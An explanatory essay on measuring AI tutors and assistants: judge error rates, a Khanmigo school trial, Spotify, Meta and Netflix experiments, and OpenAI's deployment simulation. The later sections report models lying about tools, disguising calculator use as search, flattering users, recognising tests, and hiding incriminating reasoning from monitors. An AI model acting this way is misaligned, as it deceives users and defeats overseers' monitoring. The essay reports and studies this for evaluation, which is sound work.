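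The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both versions. Suppose the new tutor explains its steps more clearly, so that the maths judge's false positive rate drops from 5% to 3%, while the tutor's true error rate rises from 5.6% to 6.5%. The judge would flag 6.6% of the new conversations, and correcting with the old 5% would give an error rate of 3.0%, so errors would seem to have almost halved when they had risen. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Judges marking two models' answers to biology questions were far less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating a judge's error rates separately for each version, which requires more human labels.

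The labelled conversations also have to resemble the live ones. The experts who built the engagement scale chose conversations for variety, and about a fifth of the 344 were constructive. The judge wrongly labelled 6 of the other 272 as constructive, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. But it labelled only 0.7% of all live conversations as constructive, so correcting for a 2.2% false-positive rate would make the estimated share of constructive conversations negative. The judge must make this mistake less often on live conversations, perhaps because most of them are so clearly passive.

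### A two-year trial in 18 schools

Next-item correctness covers the few minutes after a conversation. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) measured maths learning over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in maths and attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software. This produced 53 groups, 28 with Khanmigo and 25 without.

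Assignment by grade captures the effect of everything the program changes, including whether students open the tutor. But the estimate is less precise, because 53 groups give far less information than hundreds of thousands of conversations.

Students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year on a national maths test, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more, but the difference between the years could be due to chance.

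Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a figure of 0.14. His article *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* describes it as the gain of students who stayed in remedial sessions for the whole second year. The researchers did not compare those students directly, because students leave the sessions when they improve. Instead, they divided the second-year gain by the share of time students spent in the sessions, about 61%. This assumes that students stop benefiting when they leave, so 0.14 is an upper bound if the benefit lasts. Khan is right that the comparison with other maths software makes the trial a demanding test of the whole program.

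The trial can't isolate Khanmigo's contribution, because no group used Khan Academy without it. Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain per hour of practice with an earlier estimate for Khan Academy alone. The gain was 0.0072 standard deviations per hour with Khanmigo, while the earlier estimate was 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. The results are similar, so the tutor may have added nothing, but the new estimate's standard error of 0.0040 is too large to rule out a useful contribution.

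Records of students' activity are more informative. Among 563 students in the second year, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were short.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
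| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off task | 9.3% |

A bare answer isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a tutor that asks small questions tends to get short replies. But students' own questions and explanations made up only about one message in seven.

Barshay (2026) writes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that many students tried to get the answer and largely stopped using the tutor when it refused. If so, a version that withholds answers more reliably could do well in a conversation-level test while driving students away. But the trial did not vary how readily Khanmigo gave answers, so it can't show that refusals caused the low use. Oreopoulos's broader explanation, given to Chalkbeat, was that the tutor is ready for a keen student but most students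 don't use it that way.

### Why gains per conversation can leave little trace

The results of the live experiments and the school trial are compatible. An experiment that compares two versions of Khanmigo shows which is better, but not whether either is better than practising without a tutor. Khan Academy also ran many of its tests during the trial's second year, so the students had the resulting improvements for at most part of the trial.

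A real gain per conversation produces only a small overall gain when students rarely start one. Suppose a student solves 65% of problems, and a new version of the tutor raises her success on the next problem by 3%, to about 67%. If she uses the tutor on 14 problems in every hundred, she solves about 0.3 more problems per hundred (14 × 0.02). A gain of that size would be almost impossible to detect in a trial with 53 groups.

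Some of the gain also fades. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment in the same district that gave more than 6,000 students a practice program called NUMI, with or without an AI tutor that stepped in after mistakes. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the next attempt after a mistake. On a test a week later, without the tutor, they got 40.2% right on the skill they had practised first, compared with 37.0% for the others, a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.065). The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because some students also had the tutor's help on the next attempt. But *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across studies,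 with clear gains while students have the AI and mixed results when they work without it.

The NUMI tutor also added about three minutes to the average recovery from a mistake, and students with the tutor completed fewer problems. Next-item correctness doesn't count problems a student never reaches, but an end-of-year test reflects both better answers and lost practice.

Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo so that it opens by itself after a wrong answer. Showing the chat window may not be enough, since Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo when Khan Academy made the window open by default in January 2026. Khan told Barshay that he also plans to let a problem redone with Khanmigo's help count towards completing an exercise. That will probably produce more conversations whether or not students think harder, so the number of conversations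 won't show whether the redesign worked. Because schools can now switch the assistant off, Khan Academy could run a more direct test by randomly choosing classes to practise with or without Khanmigo and comparing their end-of-year scores.

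## Predicting live results before release at Spotify and OpenAI

Each of Khan Academy's live experiments takes a week or two, and a company with hundreds of ideas can't test them all that way. Spotify uses model judges to predict what users will do and choose which ideas to test live. OpenAI replays old conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave.

### Spotify's order of work

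Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, published in May 2026, describes the process as a funnel. A model judge first scores candidate versions for qualities such as relevance, coherence and tone, and the team drops the weak ones. The team then runs an A/B test on the remaining versions to decide what to release. Afterwards, it runs the judge on the outputs from the test to see whether users did better with the version the judge scored higher. If they didn't, the judge is measuring something that doesn't matter to users, and the team adjusts it.

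For example, a team might build a judge to flag recommendations that don't suit the listener. The team can use it to find common faults and confirm that there are fewer after a fix. Only an experiment can show whether the listeners who got better recommendations were less likely to leave.

About 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with the release of an improvement, which amounts to roughly 1,200 improvements a year from more than 10,000 experiments. About 64% of tests produce what Spotify's *Beyond Winning* calls learning, or enough valid information for a decision. According to InfoQ (2025), that decision can be to release the change, to abandon it because it made something worse, or, if the test was large enough to detect an effect, to conclude that there was none. The remaining tests had a fault in the set-up, had too few users or stopped early.

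Spotify teams also roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary ("guardrail") metrics, such as crash rates or the share of users who stay. Spotify writes that no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. A judge that reads a recommendation can't detect that the new version crashes more phones. But some of the 42% may not have been harmful. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, attributes the rollbacks to guardrail metrics but also includes features that merely failed to improve their target. Spotify published the article on the site where it sells its testing platform, so it has an interest in making live tests look necessary.

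Suppose 12 of every 100 ideas would succeed in a live test, and a judge passes 80% of those and 40% of the rest. About 45 ideas pass, and 21% of them would succeed. A company with room for 100 live tests would then find about 21 improvements instead of 12, but it would need about 223 ideas to fill the tests and would unknowingly discard a fifth of the good ones. If the judge passed good and bad ideas at the same rate, the success rate would stay at 12%, even if its grades closely matched those of human readers. Spotify gives no figure for how much its judges have raised its own success rate.

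### Why live tests are scarce

An A/B test needs enough users for a real effect to stand out from chance. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2 × variance / n), where n is the number of users in each group. To meet the standard, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to count as significant, plus 0.84 so that 80% of tests reach that point. Solving for n gives

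n per group = 2 × 2.8² × variance / effect² ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

If 10% of users do something, such as subscribe, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 576 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,400 |
| 10% to 10.2% | 360,000 |
| 10% to 10.1% | 1,440,000 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of users needed. A shop that handles 2,000 complaints a week would need almost seven years to detect a move from 10% to 10.2%. Rydberg notes that CUPED, a method that uses data on the same users from before the experiment, can cut the required number by about half. The shop's test would still take more than three years.

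Large companies have enough users for experiments but can run only a limited number at once. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, explain that experiments at Meta can share users only when they change separate parts of a product. Each experiment on Meta's assistant takes seven days to produce results and settles only a handful of the comparisons teams want to make.

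### When a judge could replace a live test

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its grades with people's. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a company deciding whether to skip an A/B test should instead check whether past changes that raised the judge's score also raised the live metric, and by how much. A judge may recognise politer replies perfectly even if politeness has no effect on whether customers return.

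Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, illustrates this with a support assistant and a record of 200 past changes. Live success is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human. In the example, the judged gain explains 60% of the variation in the true live gain. If both gains are in percentage points, the record implies

predicted live gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (judged gain − 0.5)

A judged gain of 2.94 points predicts a live gain of 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so there is a 10% chance that the live effect is zero or negative. A company that accepts that risk could release any change with a judged gain of at least 2.94 points and drop any with a judged loss of more than 3.02. Although the judge is a good predictor, only 14% of changes would qualify for release and 6% for rejection, and the other 80% would still need a live test.

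A company could also fail to notice that its judge is this good, because small tests measure both gains imprecisely. In the example, this noise would reduce the share of variation the judge appears to explain from 60% to 24%. Schultzberg corrects for the noise by subtracting the known measurement error. That correction doesn't help if the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, the problem Fiedler found with judges of biology answers. If the judge misses 13% of the new version's good replies and 10% of the old version's, a true improvement of 2 points becomes an apparent loss of 0.25 points.

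On real data, Schultzberg found almost no relationship between a model's ratings and clicks. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly headlines from the website Upworthy described what readers would get. Across 183 A/B tests of headlines, the difference in ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks after the correction. Under the formula, a headline could be released untested only if its judged gain was at least 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test. This was a hard case for the judge because a headline that withholds the point may get more clicks than a clear one.

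The bank Nubank had a better result with its customer support agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports a strong correlation between offline simulation scores and live results. But the gain in its live test on card deliveries was large, with the share of customers who served themselves rising by 29 percentage points. By the sample-size formula, about 50 customers in each group are enough to detect a gain of that size. A score that predicts such gains may still not be able to rank two versions that differ by half a point.

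A company that releases high-scoring changes without A/B testing them stops learning whether high scores still predict live gains. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random share of those changes.

### Predicting engagement at Meta

Li and colleagues at Meta built an offline score to predict live engagement. Each candidate version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 stored conversations. A classifier, trained on records of real users, estimates how likely each user would be to return within six hours. A formula then converts the difference between two versions' average scores into a predicted effect on engagement over seven days. The formula also uses three other features, including whether the new model belongs to a more or less capable tier than the old one.

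The study covers 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The main test is on 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. The formula made 75 clear predictions of a rise or fall, and the live tests found 68 clear changes. The two matched 58 times. As with HealthBench's grader, F1 divides the matches by the average of the two counts:

F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

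| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Models from different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Models from the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

The classifier alone predicted the wrong direction in 31 comparisons, while the full formula never did. But nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier was usually wrong about the direction and the tier feature corrected it. The gain of 3.7 points within a tier could be due to chance. Meta most needs predictions for comparisons within a tier, because teams mainly use the score to choose between training checkpoints or wordings of the assistant's instructions.

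On another set of 157 comparisons, the new score had an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other evaluators in use at Meta, some of them model judges, had an F1 of 46.7%. The researchers made each prediction before the corresponding experiment, but they chose how to analyse the results afterwards.

They recommend using the score to decide what to test, and live experiments and human review to decide what to release. They also warn that engagement isn't the same as the user's welfare. A perfect predictor of engagement would presumably have favoured the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's model flatter users.

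### High accuracy without any skill

Some companies sell model judges as a way to predict the winner of an A/B test. One of them, Squoosh, tested its own method in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash was shown screenshots of two versions of a web page and voted 16 to 20 times on which had won a real test. The company pre-registered its experiments, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the predictions. On 330 tests, the judge's kappa with the real results was 0.141, only slightly better than chance.

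Accuracy would have made the judge look far better. The new version had won 76% of the tests in the collection, so always picking it would have given 76% accuracy. In a later check on held-out tests, the judge's votes were unanimous on 33.

| | New version won | Old version won |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picked the new version | 25 | 2 |
| Judge picked the old version | 6 | 0 |

On the 33 cases where it was most confident, the judge was right on 25, or 75.8%. Always picking the new version would have been right on 31, or 93.9%. The judge's kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Accuracy can also mislead at Spotify, where most ideas fail and a judge that predicted failure for every idea would be right 88% of the time.

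Dooskin also recalculated the results and found that 44% of the recorded winners came from tests whose difference could have been due to chance. The judge agreed with those winners more than with the reliable ones. Dooskin suggests that the model judges web pages by the same standards as the people who compiled the collection. On the reliable results alone, kappa was 0.108, and its confidence interval included zero.

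Fifteen experts with at least two years' experience of A/B testing had the same problem. They predicted the results of 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53, so a team could easily take their agreement as a sign that they were right. Letting the judge abstain when its votes were divided looked promising at first, as it answered on 49% of tests with a kappa of 0.311 on the reliable results. But Dooskin chose that threshold after looking at four, and a later check on unanimous votes did not confirm that confident verdicts are better, though 33 cases are too few to rule it out.

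These experiments used web pages, and a screenshot may contain too little information to predict what thousands of shoppers will do. A judge of chatbot answers can at least check whether an answer solves the user's problem.

### Judge-approved explanations at Netflix

Netflix showed a very large audience text that a language-model judge had approved. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes short messages that explain why the service recommends a title. A model writes each message, and the judge checks it against three essential criteria. If the message fails, the writing model gets the judge's reason and up to three more attempts before the system drops the message. More than 75% of the messages passed.

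For five weeks, tens of millions of members either saw these explanations in the mobile app or saw none. With explanations, viewing of titles new to the member rose by 0.2% and sessions in which the member found something to play rose by 0.3%, both in relative terms. If half of all sessions end in a play, a 0.2% relative rise is 0.1 percentage points, and a test needs about 4 million people in each group to detect it.

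The experiment shows that the explanations were useful, but not that the judge's scores predict what members do. Testing that would require showing explanations to both groups and applying the judge's filter to only one, since the unfiltered messages might have worked just as well. Netflix has a separate reason to keep the filter, which is partly there to stop offensive or misleading messages. Such messages could damage members' trust without changing average viewing in five weeks.

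### Replaying conversations at OpenAI

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick user messages at random from real conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and model graders count the known kinds. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is public, the same graders count the behaviour in real conversations, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

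The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The study tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content or falsely claiming to have finished work.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI pre-registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live rates. The published figures use the April forecasts. Six of the 20 follow, as rates per 100,000 replies.

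| Behaviour | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting it to the user as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how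 far anyone can rely on the current method.

### What the forecasts add

OpenAI already had a simpler way to judge a new model: testing it on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts predicted only 7. Testing on difficult prompts shows how a model handles hard cases but not how often those cases occur in actual use.

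The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual live rate than the previous model's rate was on 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer on 8. But developers don't know before the release which rates will change that much, so they can't rely on the simulation for only those behaviours.

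To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its live rates. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the test environment. Flaws in the environment explained most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The shop could easily make a similar mistake by testing its assistant on last month's complaint with today's order record. If the record shows that the refund has already gone out, the assistant's reply will differ from the one a customer would have received.

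The environment is harder to reproduce when the model works as an agent, since it may call hundreds of tools and change files. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original records and the code as it stood at the time. A third model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model didn't have the records and code, that figure was only 11.6%.

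As with a staged release, the sample size limits how rare a failure the simulation can reveal. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding rarer failures requires tests designed to provoke them.

Another weakness of ordinary tests is that models recognise them and may behave better as a result. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. Outside researchers can get some of the same benefit from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

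### Forecasting users and forecasting models

OpenAI's forecasts use the same graders to count the same behaviour before and after release. Spotify and Meta have to connect a score for some text with what a person does hours or days later, which also depends on the person's habits, the rest of the product and what else is available that day. This helps explain why a replay can predict a tripling of lies about tools while a judge can't predict which headline people will click.

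But if the graders miss half of all cases in both the simulation and the live conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. This may become a bigger problem because some of OpenAI's graders detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitors missed. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate restrictions.

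A forecast of behaviour also doesn't show how users will respond to it. A replay with a grader for flattery could have shown before launch that the April 2025 update flattered people more, but not that they would like it. None of the 20 behaviours in the 2026 study is flattery itself. The closest are reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional reliance, and the live rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast. Because the replay covers only one reply, it can't show how people change their messages in response to a new model, as students do when Khanmigo refuses to give an answer.

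The shop could run 2,000 old complaints through a new assistant and check every claim in the replies against the order records from the time. If 1% of the replies contain an invented excuse, the shop would find about 20 before any customer saw one. It would need an A/B test to learn whether the new replies make customers slightly more likely to buy again, and at the shop's size that could take years. The complaints manager would then have to decide from experience which faults are serious enough to stop a release.
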